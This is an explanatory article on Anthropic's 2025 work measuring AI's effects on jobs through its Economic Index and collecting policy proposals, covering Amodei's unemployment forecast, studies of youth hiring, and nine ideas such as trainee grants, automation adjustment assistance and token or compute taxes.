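# Anthropic's 2025 work on AI's economic effects and possible policy responses

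## How Anthropic came to work on economic policy in 2025

Anthropic is an AI company in San Francisco that develops Claude, a family of large language models. People use Claude through a chat service, Claude.ai, and businesses build it into their own software. Several former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company that commits itself to a public purpose as well as investors' returns. In 2025 Anthropic began to study how AI affects jobs, pay and economic growth, and to collect proposals for how governments could respond. It published its first data on how people use Claude for work in February, recruited academic economists as advisers in April, offered to fund outside research in June and described nine policy ideas in October.

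Anthropic's founders have said that the best way to keep powerful models safe is to develop them first, with safety in mind, as Albergotti reported in *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact* (2025). Critics have accused the company of using safety and regulation to consolidate its power and raise its valuation. Its economic work is open to a similar suspicion, because Anthropic sells the product whose effects it measures.

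### Usage data and outside advisers

The first step was the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and public datasets that began on 10 February 2025. Anthropic (2025) said at the launch that it started the Index because AI would have a major impact on how people work, and records of actual use could show the change as it happened, without surveys or forecasts. Anthropic's researchers sorted about one million conversations with Claude by the work task each resembled.

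They also sorted the conversations by how the work got done. The Index calls it automation when Claude does a task with little human involvement, such as formatting a document, and augmentation when Claude works on a task with the user, for instance by brainstorming, explaining something or checking a draft. In the first report, 57% of use was augmentation and 43% was automation. These categories describe conversations and don't measure effects on jobs. A person who asks Claude for a whole memo, which counts as automation, may then rewrite it by hand. A worker whom Claude only assists may get so much more done that the employer needs fewer people.

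In February Anthropic wrote that its data offered no policy prescriptions, and that answers would have to come from a mix of evidence, values and experience. But it asked economists and policy experts for comments. Some had already discussed early findings and drafts with its researchers, including Anton Korinek and John List, who both became official advisers that spring, and Benjamin Krause, executive director of the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute for Economics. Anthropic later formed a partnership with the institute that gave Chicago economists access to Claude, training in using it for research, and workshops on the Index.

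On 28 April Anthropic announced an Economic Advisory Council to advise it on AI's effects on labour markets and growth and suggest future directions for the Index. Eight is the better-supported figure for the council's initial size. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI’s Economic Implications* lists eight members, and Verdict describes them as founding members. A later University of Virginia article, Hendrick's *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council*, gives the number as ten but doesn't list the names. Two people may have joined by then, since Anthropic planned to enlarge the group over time, according to Shapiro's *Anthropic Forms Economic Advisory Council to Guide AI Impact Research*.

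Four of the eight members had held public office. Tomas Philipson was acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers during Donald Trump's first term, and List, of the University of Chicago, had also served on the council. Silvana Tenreyro, of the London School of Economics (LSE), had helped set interest rates at the Bank of England. Ioana Marinescu, of the University of Pennsylvania, was principal economist in the antitrust division of the US Department of Justice from 2022 to 2024. She works on safety nets and competition policy for an economy with AI, according to the Kleinman Center's profile *Ioana Marinescu*. The other members were Tyler Cowen of George Mason University, who leads the market-oriented Mercatus Center; Oeindrila Dube of the University of Chicago, who studies conflict; John Horton of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who studies labour markets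 and AI; and Korinek, of the University of Virginia, who works on the economics of advanced AI.

Their preferences differ a good deal. In Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025), the October post, Cowen backs faster permits for energy projects and other construction. Marinescu favours insurance for people who lose their jobs to AI, Horton speaks well of value-added taxes, and Korinek wants economists to study taxes on AI itself. The post quotes none of the other four, so their views on its ideas are harder to determine. Hendrick reported that Korinek took no pay for his role, to stay independent as a researcher.

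### Amodei's forecast

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder, warned in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He was referring to jobs in fields like technology, finance, law and consulting. The US unemployment rate at the time was a little over 4%.

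Axios reported that Amodei and others expected companies to first stop opening new positions, then stop replacing people who left, and finally hand existing jobs to AI agents, which are systems that carry out work on their own once given a goal. Amodei said he was speaking out because the makers of the technology had a duty to be honest about what was coming, and governments and other AI companies were "sugar-coating" it. He presented the Index as part of the same warning and hoped it would prompt other AI companies to publish how workers use their models. He also suggested a small tax on AI companies' revenue.

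Amodei based the forecast on his expectation that use would shift towards automation in perhaps two years or less as models improved, not on the Index. Anthropic had found no evidence in its February data that AI was taking over entire jobs, and most of the use it recorded was augmentation. His expectation is a judgement about how fast models will improve and firms will adopt them, which a record of past conversations cannot confirm.

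Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, objected that his company worked with businesses of every kind and had seen no evidence of wholesale replacement of entry-level workers. But Lightcap was describing what employers had done up to June 2025, while Amodei was talking about the next five years. Better evidence came in early 2026 from two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory. They found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, TechInformed reported, but found tentative signs that hiring into those occupations had slowed for workers aged 22 to 25. If Amodei were right about the mechanism, one would expect slower hiring of young workers to appear first. This is still a long way from 10% unemployment, and his forecast runs until 2030.

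Amodei gave the interview after a day on stage promoting Claude's ability to write code, and he acknowledged that critics would call his warning hype. A prediction that AI will replace office workers is also a claim about how good the product is. He repeated his explanation for the warning in a June 2026 essay, which Newsday covered, writing that he had no wish to be a "prophet of doom" and wanted policymakers and companies to have the best chance to adapt.

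Amodei's deeper worry in the interview was about who would receive the income from AI. He argued that ordinary people have leverage in a democracy because the economy needs their work. Economists track how income is divided using the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as pay rather than to the owners of capital as profit, interest or rent. If a country earns $100 and workers receive $60 of it, the labour share is 60%. If firms then use AI to raise the total to $120 while the wage bill stays at $60, the labour share drops to 50%, even if nobody's pay has gone down. Governments care about the figure because much of their revenue comes from taxes on pay, and a country could grow richer while that tax base did not grow.

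### The Economic Futures Program

Anthropic launched the Economic Futures Program on 27 June 2025. Its reasoning had changed since February, and it now said that publishing data was not enough and that people also had to discuss possible solutions. The program consisted of research grants, events where researchers and officials could debate policy proposals, and an expansion of the Index to track AI use over a longer period. Anthropic did not mention Amodei's forecast in the announcement, but Albergotti presented the program as a response to the concerns behind the forecast. Sarah Heck, who ran Anthropic's policy programs, told him that she wanted more people to study the subject and that the company would try to be "politically agnostic" in choosing whom to fund.

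Anthropic's published terms offered research grants of $10,000 to $50,000 for direct costs such as data access or assistants' pay. Recipients also received advice on working with the Index data and $5,000 in credits for using Claude in their analyses. In return, they had to do original empirical research, using statistical methods or new data, and present their findings within six months. Anthropic aimed the offer at academic economists, data scientists and doctoral students with strong quantitative training. It planned to make 20 to 50 grants, with the first due in mid-August.

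In a separate call for policy proposals, applicants submitted a brief of two to three pages that set out a specific measure, the evidence for it and the steps needed to carry it out. Governments or other organisations had to be able to adopt the measure within 18 months. Applicants with the best briefs would present them at a symposium in Washington or London, and would receive a fee and have their travel paid.

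The main attraction of this design was its speed. Academic studies often take years to appear, and a finding about the models of 2025 may be out of date by the time a journal prints it. Six months is enough to analyse existing payroll records or job advertisements, run a survey, or carry out a short experiment, but it is too short for the studies that would be most informative about policy. To learn whether retraining helps people who have lost their jobs, for example, researchers need to train one group, leave a similar group untrained and follow the earnings of both for years, and $50,000 would cover little of the cost. The emphasis on quantitative economics also left little room for researchers who study workplaces through interviews and observation.

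The 18-month rule had a similar effect on the policy side, favouring changes to existing laws and schemes, such as a new tax deduction or a training subsidy, over new institutions. The timetable also favoured such changes, since the deadline for Washington fell four weeks after the launch and suited people who already had a proposal ready. A national value-added tax or a sovereign wealth fund could hardly pass the 18-month test in the United States, yet both appear among the October ideas. Anthropic drew on its council and independent researchers as well as the open call, which may be how the larger ideas got in.

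The suggested research questions also leaned in one direction. Anthropic asked how to speed up beneficial adoption of AI and which regulatory reforms would help growth, alongside questions about retraining, income support and taxes. It did not ask whether governments should ever slow the adoption of AI, or how much say workers should have over its use in their workplace. Applicants could propose their own topics, but the list is a fair guide to what Anthropic expected to fund.

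### The symposia and the October post

The half-day Washington symposium took place in September at Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy. Amodei opened it by calling for urgent thought about how to share the wealth that AI creates, according to the school's *McCourt and Anthropic explore the promise and uncertainty posed by AI's impacts*. Cowen then interviewed Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders and its head of policy. The presentations ranged from small businesses to the immigration system. Andreas Kern, who teaches at the school, spoke about using AI to predict financial crises and argued that governments would have to manage people's sense of fairness as carefully as the economic changes.

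The same month, Anthropic also held the Anthropic Futures Forum in Washington, where policymakers and business leaders could attend a session on preparing the workforce for AI and watch demonstrations of Claude. The company was talking to some of the same kinds of people about both AI's risks to jobs and buying Claude.

That autumn Anthropic also committed $10 million to the Economic Futures Program for research and further symposia. This was a large increase over the grants it had planned in June, which would have cost at most $2.5 million (fifty grants of $50,000).

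On 14 October Anthropic published the post with the nine policy ideas, arranged by how badly AI might disrupt the labour market. Its *Economic Futures Symposium proposals* page notes that many of the proposals from Washington contributed to them. Anthropic gave two reasons for publishing. Users were increasingly handing Claude complete tasks instead of working through them with it, and the company expected that trend to accelerate. It also argued that nobody knew how large the disruption would be, and that governments would be better prepared if they examined their options before finding out. Anthropic wrote that the ideas did not necessarily represent its own positions. The post dealt more directly with policy than the Index had in February, but Anthropic still left most of the recommending to others. The exception was faster permits and power connections for data centres, which it had already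 been advocating in its own name. In June 2026 it proposed a broader set of economic policies of its own in the Economic Policy Framework.

The London symposium followed at LSE on 5 November and opened the program's European branch. Anthropic invited over a hundred people from government, universities and civil society, on the grounds that AI use was growing fast in Europe while debate about its effects on work had barely begun. Anthropic also extended the research grants to British and EU researchers and promised more detailed data on how Europeans use Claude. The speakers included Anna Thomas of the Institute for the Future of Work, Anna Valero of LSE and the Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy, according to LSE's *Symposium explores the policy and research priorities needed to maximise AI’s economic* (2025). Participants then held roundtables on automation and the labour market, taxes and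 social insurance, and whether governments have the capacity to measure what is happening. Cosmina Dorobantu, a professor at LSE, asked whether AI would displace workers and reduce the labour share, and what could keep its benefits from going to only a few people.

Much less is public about the research grants than about the events. In July 2026, Anthropic said in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) that it had found it hard to manage many small grants at once. It did not say how many grants it had made, name a recipient or cite a result. The new $200 million fund will not directly support any project below $1 million, and individual researchers can no longer apply on their own behalf.

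## What records of Claude's use show about work

Economists often study a new technology by splitting jobs into tasks, because machines usually take over parts of a job before all of it. For example, radiologists and security screeners both look for patterns in images, so software that recognises such patterns would change part of each job. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues took this approach in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, the first study for the Anthropic Economic Index. They matched conversations with Claude to O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the nearly 20,000 tasks that make them up.

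### How the first study sorted conversations

The million or so conversations took place on the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai from 16 to 23 December 2024. The sample excluded companies on business plans and developers using the API, which lets other software send requests to Claude. Only the side analyses of skills and of differences between Claude models used data from January 2025.

To protect privacy, the researchers used Clio, a tool in which Claude labels the conversations and people see only the totals. They counted a task only if at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts matched it.

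The full list of O*NET tasks was too long for Claude to consider at once, so the researchers arranged it as a tree, with 12 broad categories at the top, 474 narrower ones in the middle and the 19,530 tasks at the bottom. For each conversation, Claude chose a broad category, then a narrower one beneath it, then the task that fitted best.

Suppose a user pastes in a Python script that stops with an error, Claude suggests a fix, and the user returns with a different error. A small Claude model first classifies the conversation as possibly involving an occupational task. Claude would then probably choose information technology at the top of the tree, programming and debugging in the middle, and a task such as modifying software to correct errors at the bottom. O*NET links each task to one or more occupations, so the conversation adds to the count for, say, computer programmers. If several occupations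 share the task, each gets an equal fraction of the count.

In a separate step, Claude labels how the user worked. This user mostly passes error messages back, so the conversation is labelled a "feedback loop", which counts as automation. If the user had suggested improvements to the code, the label would have been "task iteration", which counts as augmentation. A person is involved throughout in both cases, and the label does not depend on whether that person is a programmer, a biologist analysing data or a student.

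Handa and colleagues used five such patterns, and Anthropic published the share of each:

| Pattern | What the user does | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a whole task with little further input | Automation | 27.8% |
| Feedback loop | Reports results, such as error messages, back to Claude | Automation | 14.8% |
| Task iteration | Refines a piece of work together with Claude | Augmentation | 31.3% |
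| Learning | Asks for an explanation or information | Augmentation | 23.3% |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check the user's own work | Augmentation | 2.8% |

### What people used Claude for

Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of conversations with Claude but only 3.4% of US workers. Arts, design and media came second with 10.3%, mostly because people wanted help with writing and editing. Transport employs 9.1% of US workers but accounted for 0.3% of conversations. Use was heaviest in fairly well-paid occupations such as programming, and light among both waiters and anaesthesiologists, who do much of their work with their hands.

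Handa and colleagues found that about 36% of occupations had some Claude use in at least a quarter of their tasks, 11% in at least half and 4% in at least three quarters. Conversations matched a quarter of physical therapists' tasks, including research and patient education but not hands-on treatment. They matched half of marketing managers' tasks, including market analysis and strategy but not coordinating trade shows.

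These percentages do not measure how many physical therapists use Claude or how much of their work it does, because a task counted if at least 15 in a million conversations resembled it. The percentages also depend on how many conversations the researchers examine. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) reported that Claude was used for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations, but that figure combined several samples and could not fall as more were added.

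### How far to trust the labels

The researchers checked 150 examples of each kind of label by hand. They used conversations that users had sent feedback on, because Anthropic's privacy policy allows staff to read those. They judged Claude's choice acceptable in 95.3% of cases at the top of the tree, 91.3% in the middle and 86% for single tasks. For the five patterns of use, Claude picked the best label 90.7% of the time. With 150 examples, the margin of error on the 86% figure is between five and six percentage points, and people who send feedback may not be typical users.

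As a second check, the team had Clio group 2.8 million conversations by what users asked for and then assigned whole groups to O*NET tasks. The correlation between the two methods' results (1 would be perfect agreement) was at least 0.95 for broad occupational categories and 0.70 for occupations, but fell as low as 0.47 for individual tasks. One reason for the weaker agreement on tasks is that O*NET contains many near-duplicates, such as two differently worded tasks about finding faults in computer systems. The finding that computing dominates is therefore fairly reliable, but a ranking of individual tasks is not.

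Even if the labels were accurate, the purpose of a conversation would remain uncertain. Handa and colleagues classed 23% of conversations as unrelated to work even after the screening step. They kept them because a personal diet plan, for instance, resembles a dietitian's task. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) used different questions on a sample from November 2025 and classed 46% of Claude.ai use as work, 19% as coursework and 35% as personal. "Use" in an occupation may therefore mean that someone outside it got help with that kind of task. This could matter a great deal to dietitians if people stop paying for their advice, but it's a different effect from dietitians working faster.

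The researchers could not see what users did with Claude's output. The sample covers only Anthropic's customers, and the company expected coding to be overrepresented because it advertises Claude to programmers. O*NET is a fixed American list and has no entries for new kinds of work that AI may create. Above all, the Index contains no records of hiring, dismissals or pay. Its wage figures are the usual earnings in the matched occupation, which may be unrelated to what the user earns.

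### Whether people began to delegate more

The October post claimed that users were increasingly giving Claude complete tasks. The evidence had appeared a month earlier in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), where Appel, McCrory and colleagues compared the first sample with one from August 2025. Directive conversations rose from 27% to 39% of the total, and automation reached 49%, overtaking augmentation for the first time.

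Part of this increase came from a change in measurement. Appel and colleagues used a newer Claude model to label the August conversations. When they repeated the work with the model from the previous report, automation's share was 45% instead of 49%. In the first sample it was 41%, counting conversations that fitted neither group in the total. About half of the eight-point rise therefore disappears with the older model. Augmentation was very probably still ahead by that model's labels, since automation could have led at 45% only if about a tenth of conversations were left unlabelled. Directive use still rose when the older model was used, and the rise appeared across a wide range of occupations.

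In the next sample, taken in mid-November 2025, a month after the October post, directive use had dropped to 32%, and augmentation again exceeded automation, by 52% to 45%. Anthropic concluded that the August spike had overstated the speed of the change, though it still saw an underlying trend towards automation. It suggested that new features, such as memory across conversations, had encouraged more collaborative use. But Anthropic had changed the labelling model again, and the previous change had moved the automation share by four points, as much as the share fell from August to November. It seems safest to conclude that automation in chat rose by a few points over the year, and that the monthly changes are too close to the measurement error to explain.

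Augmentation on Claude.ai rose slightly again in February 2026. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand over whole tasks and more likely to refine work with Claude. This is evidence against its earlier suggestion that experienced users would automate more. However, the comparison does not follow the same people over time, and it excludes people who had stopped using Claude.

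Chat records cover only part of Claude's use, and coding was moving to other products. In August 2025, 77% of API use was automation, compared with about half on Claude.ai. Researchers see each API request separately, without the exchanges before and after it, so they are less likely to spot collaboration. The automation share of API use fell sharply by February 2026, when a large share of the traffic came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code breaks a job into many small requests, which Anthropic labels as separate tasks. A change in the automation share may therefore reflect how software divides up the work as well as how much people delegate.

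Better evidence of delegation came in June 2026, when Anthropic (2026) compared Claude Code with ordinary chat and Cowork, another of its products for long-running tasks. It rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. This rating differs from automation, because a request to translate a paragraph hands over the whole task but leaves Claude few decisions. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average, and about two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more when producing the same kind of output. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork but a single human instruction in Claude Code. The October claim was therefore a weak description of chat, but it fits the move to agents better. Anthropic changed its sampling methods for the June report, so it is harder to say how fast overall delegation grew.

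### From tasks to jobs

In January 2026, Anthropic tried to estimate how this use could affect the economy by having Claude judge how long each task would take a person with and without AI. If such time savings spread widely, US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, could grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade. But Claude judged that it had succeeded in only 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API requests. Allowing for failures cut the estimate to 1.2 points based on Claude.ai use and 1.0 based on API use.

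The estimate falls further if the tasks in a job depend on one another. A teacher who plans lessons faster with AI still has to spend the same hours in the classroom, which limits what the teacher can achieve. With both adjustments, Anthropic's estimate dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8 points under one assumption about how easily workers can shift between tasks. All these numbers depend on Claude's assessment of its own work, so they are better treated as a test of the assumptions than as a forecast.

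Anthropic also asked what would remain of each job if people stopped doing the tasks that Claude already handles. Those tasks require an average of 14.4 years of education, compared with 13.2 for tasks across the economy, so the remaining work would on average be less skilled. The effect varies by occupation. Travel agents would no longer plan trips but would still sell tickets, while property managers would no longer do bookkeeping but would still negotiate. Determining whether either occupation would shrink requires other data, on what employers do.

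### Hiring and unemployment

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University looked for effects of AI on employment, using payroll records from ADP and the Index's distinction between automation and augmentation. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to automate tasks.

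Another possible explanation is that young programmers would have struggled even without AI, because interest rates rose in 2022 and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The Stanford economists controlled for shocks that affected a whole company, but this does not fully rule out the explanation, since a company that needs to save money may cut junior hiring first.

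In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory measured occupations' "observed exposure" by combining what language models could do in theory with what people actually use Claude for. They found no clear rise in unemployment in exposed occupations. Young people's hiring showed a relative fall of about 14%, which they called barely statistically significant. Some of these young people may have stayed in their existing jobs or changed careers, and surveys can record job changes wrongly. TechInformed reported that Anthropic corrected a chart three days after publication because it had swapped the labels for the most exposed and unexposed groups.

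The two studies identify the same group as at risk, and they differ less on unemployment than they seem to. Official US statistics classify unemployed people by the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never worked and cannot find a first job as a programmer does not count as an unemployed programmer. If employers respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, unemployment in exposed occupations could stay low for some time.

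In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude reported few layoffs but reduced hiring. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026), Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of Anthropic's own technical hiring. The share fell from 27% to 9%, according to Dominguez's *The Agent Workforce Kit* (2026). This doesn't prove that Anthropic hired fewer juniors, since it may have hired many more senior people. Companies that have reorganised around Claude may also be unusual, rather than early examples of a wider change.

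Claude's users also expect junior workers to be more at risk of losing their jobs. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 users in spring 2026, and 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year. More than a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing theirs above 60%. The sample leaned heavily towards programmers and managers, and only 12% of respondents were women.

### McCrory's essay and Amodei's changing forecast

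Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in a July 2026 essay that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. The rate was 4.2% in June, there were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and employment among people of prime working age was near its highest level in decades, according to *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Workers whose jobs contained many tasks that people automate with Claude had fared no worse than others. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year, but he acknowledged that hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI had weakened.

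His explanation was that AI's abilities remain uneven. Claude does not handle every task in any O*NET occupation, and people still have to direct complex work and catch mistakes. This is a good reason to doubt that whole occupations will soon disappear, but a weaker reason to expect that employment won't fall. If AI does half the work of a ten-person team, the employer may keep only five people, even though each still has essential tasks.

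Amodei forecast unemployment of 10–20% within one to five years. The one-year version has failed, but the five-year version runs until 2030. McCrory's evidence covers the present and his prediction covers only the next year, so both men could be right. They disagree more about how AI will affect demand for workers, and Amodei has changed his emphasis on this several times.

In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay. He sounded more hopeful in May, when he said that if AI automated 90% of a job, people would concentrate on the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. He cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of something when it becomes cheaper to use, as happened with coal after steam engines improved.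 For the number of jobs in his example to stay the same, customers would have to buy ten times as much of the work, which is conceivable for software but hard to imagine for tax returns. In June he was more pessimistic again, suggesting that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and called for responses including wage insurance and universal basic income.

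Lichtenberg judged that McCrory's data undermined the size and timing of Amodei's original forecast but gave some support to the May 2026 version. McCrory allowed that the outcome could be much more disruptive if AI began to automate innovation. The disagreement depends largely on speed, according to the economic model in Anthropic's 2026 *Scenarios for our Economic Future*. In that model, US unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI roughly doubles normal economic growth. Knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer only in scenarios where the economy grows faster than it ever has.

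## The nine policy ideas of October 2025

Anthropic sorted the nine ideas in its October post into three groups by scenario. Four were for nearly all scenarios, including those in which few people lose their jobs. Two were for moderate disruption, in which AI lowers wages and eliminates jobs across large parts of the workforce. The other three were for fast disruption, with dramatic job losses and growing inequality.

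Anthropic set no numerical thresholds, so two governments with the same unemployment rate could disagree about which scenario they were in. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) quantifies a similar range of outcomes for the US. In its most severe case, AI gradually raises the unemployment rate by two percentage points and lowers the share of adults in the labour force by four points over 30 years. Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment within five years is far more extreme.

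Anthropic endorsed only one of the nine ideas, faster permits for AI infrastructure. It wrote that taxes on tokens and compute "deserve serious study", even though they would reduce its revenue and profits. It relayed the other seven without taking a position.

### Ideas for nearly all scenarios

Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank, proposed grants of $10,000 a year for employers that create formal trainee positions. Employers could run the training themselves or work with unions, industry associations or community colleges. The money would come from redirecting existing subsidies for higher education. Anthropic suggested that taxes on AI use could also contribute.

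The grants would address the weak hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI. Dynan and colleagues explain that junior jobs often serve as apprenticeships, because beginners do useful work while they learn. If AI takes over that work, employers have less reason to hire beginners, especially since a rival may later poach the people they train. But some employers would collect the grant for positions they would have created anyway. If half the positions were of this kind, each additional one would cost $20,000. Past US training programmes have had mixed results, and the best came from those that screened applicants, taught skills for industries with strong local demand and gave trainees other support.

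Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center wants the US tax code to let companies deduct the cost of all job-related training immediately. Companies can deduct the full cost of an AI system in the year they buy it, but they face restrictions on deducting training costs. Sharfuddin would also remove the $5,250 annual cap on education benefits that employees can receive tax-free. Under the cap, an employee whose employer pays $12,000 towards a degree may owe tax on $6,750 of it.

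The weakness of this idea is that the incentive is small. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a new $5,000 deduction saves a profitable company $1,050, and a company without profits saves nothing that year. A company that could already deduct the cost over several years gains only by getting the tax savings sooner. The deduction is unlikely to sway an employer that could save a whole salary by using AI, though it might matter when the choice is close.

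David Gamage, a tax policy expert, proposed closing gaps in business taxation so that governments would not lose revenue as AI spreads. He would stop large businesses from avoiding the corporate tax on profits by organising as partnerships. He would also treat a multinational and its subsidiaries as one business and divide its profit according to where its customers are. If a company made a $1 billion profit worldwide and 5% of its sales were in one state, that state would tax $50 million, even if a subsidiary in a tax haven owned its software.

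Gamage argues that governments that act first will be in a better position. But if other governments keep taxing profits under the old rules, companies could pay tax twice on the same income. Foreign governments may also retaliate. When European countries introduced taxes on digital services, which fell largely on American companies, the US threatened them with tariffs.

The permitting idea is to speed up construction of data centres, power plants and transmission lines. Anthropic wrote that new power plants typically wait four to six years for approval to connect to the US grid, and that state reviews can make new transmission lines take ten years or more to build. It proposed analysing the environmental effects of common types of facility in advance, so that agencies would not have to start from scratch on each project. It also wanted the federal government to use its powers to speed up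 critical transmission lines.

Faster construction would create building jobs and could raise productivity, but it would do little for an office worker whose employer replaces her with AI. It could even lead her employer to replace her sooner, by making AI cheaper and more plentiful. Anthropic would also benefit most directly from this idea, since it needs data centres to train and run Claude. Advance reviews would save the most time for standard buildings on ordinary sites, but a general analysis may miss local problems such as a water shortage.

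### Assistance for workers who lose jobs to AI

Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning outlined an Automation Adjustment Assistance programme for moderate disruption, modelled on Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the US programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. The new programme's budget could start at about $700 million a year, roughly what TAA cost, and change with the pace of job losses. If the budget had to grow, a tax on AI revenue at companies with very high market values could pay for it. Marinescu has a similar idea, which she calls "AI insurance".

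Under TAA, workers or their representatives filed a petition with the government. If investigators found that foreign competition had contributed significantly to their layoffs, the workers could receive tuition and weekly payments while they trained. Those aged 50 or over could instead take a lower-paid job and receive wage insurance, which covered half the difference in pay for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. Someone who went from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 one would get $5,000 a year.

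Studies of TAA reached different conclusions. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) compared participants with similar unemployed people who were not eligible. In the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 less than one comparison group and about the same as another, whose members had used up their unemployment benefits. Participants' total income over the four years was lower, even including the payments they received. The costs to society exceeded the benefits, unless the programme had also made it easier to pass free-trade policies.

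The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* criticised the programme, noting that only 37% of trainees found work in the occupation they had trained for. It also rejected the recession as an excuse, because it hurt both participants and the comparison group. But the recession may have hurt participants more. D'Amico and Schochet pointed out that many people in the comparison group had probably returned to work before the economy collapsed, while participants were still in training and had to look for jobs during the recession. Four years was also a short time to recover the cost of training that could last more than two.

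A later study, Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2022), was much more favourable. It used census records on 300,000 workers and relied on some TAA investigators approving more petitions than others. Petitions reached investigators more or less at random, so similar workers could get different decisions. Over the next ten years, workers whose petitions succeeded earned $50,000 more in total and were more likely to be in the labour force, although their advantage in annual earnings faded by the end of the decade.

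Hyman's result deserves more weight as evidence of how assistance affects workers, because it compares groups formed by chance rather than by matching people on their records. People who choose training may have worse job prospects that the records do not show. But the result applies best to borderline petitions, where the choice of investigator could change the outcome, and higher earnings do not prove that the programme was worth its cost.

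The evidence for wage insurance is also encouraging. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares workers just old enough to qualify with slightly younger ones who did not. Those who qualified were more likely to have a job in the short run and earned more in total over the long run, mainly because they spent less time out of work. The higher total earnings suggest that the subsidy did not cause a serious problem of workers getting stuck in poor jobs.

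TAA's greatest failure was missing many of the people it was meant to help. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) recounts that the government approved none of the 26 petitions filed in the programme's first six years. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and approvals rose to cover nearly 700,000 workers in 1980. The Reagan administration then took a harder line, and the approval rate fell from 81% to below 15% within a year. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

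Under a version for AI, it would be even harder to prove why someone lost a job. Suppose an advertising agency dismisses a copywriter after a client starts writing its own advertisements with Claude. The agency may not know why the client left, and it may have been losing money anyway. Customs agencies record imports, but nobody keeps a similar record of work that moves to AI. Dynan and colleagues suggest that governments could look instead for mass layoffs, falling employment in an occupation or large losses of earnings. Another option is to expand unemployment insurance, which does not depend on why someone lost a job. But it usually replaces only about half of previous pay, up to a cap, for 26 weeks, which may be too short for someone who has to change occupation.

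The proposed starting budget of $700 million is also small for a moderate scenario. Dynan and colleagues describe a case in which AI leaves three million more Americans unemployed or outside the labour force at any given time. The budget comes to about $233 for each of them. Mittal and Manning allowed for the programme to grow, but expanding it slowly would repeat one of TAA's main faults.

### Taxes on tokens and compute

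A token tax is a charge on the use of AI models, and a compute tax is a charge on the hardware that runs them. Korinek and Lee Lockwood, economists at the University of Virginia, proposed studying both. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) argues that the choice between them depends on whether humans or AI systems consume most of what the economy produces.

Their concern is that taxes on work will raise less as the labour share falls. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, restate the result as a formula for the most that a government can collect from labour taxes, as a share of national output:

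(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much people reduce their taxable work when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46% of output when capital receives 40% of income, but less than 10% when capital receives 90%. The government would then need another source of revenue.

In Korinek and Lockwood's first stage, AI does more of the work, but people still buy most of the results. For this stage, Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing what people consume, including AI services. A token tax can do this if it applies to people who pay for a chatbot at home but exempts businesses that use AI to make something else. Without the exemption, an accounting firm would pay the tax on its AI use and pass the cost on to a furniture maker, which would pay tax on its own AI use. Customers would then pay several layers of tax on a chair, and businesses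 would have a reason to avoid AI even where it was the cheapest way to do a job.

A compute tax inherently has this problem, because chips are a means of production. A hospital might decide against a system for reading scans because the tax made it too expensive, leaving its patients worse off. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. A token tax that exempts businesses still discourages people from buying AI services they would have found useful, but it doesn't discourage investment.

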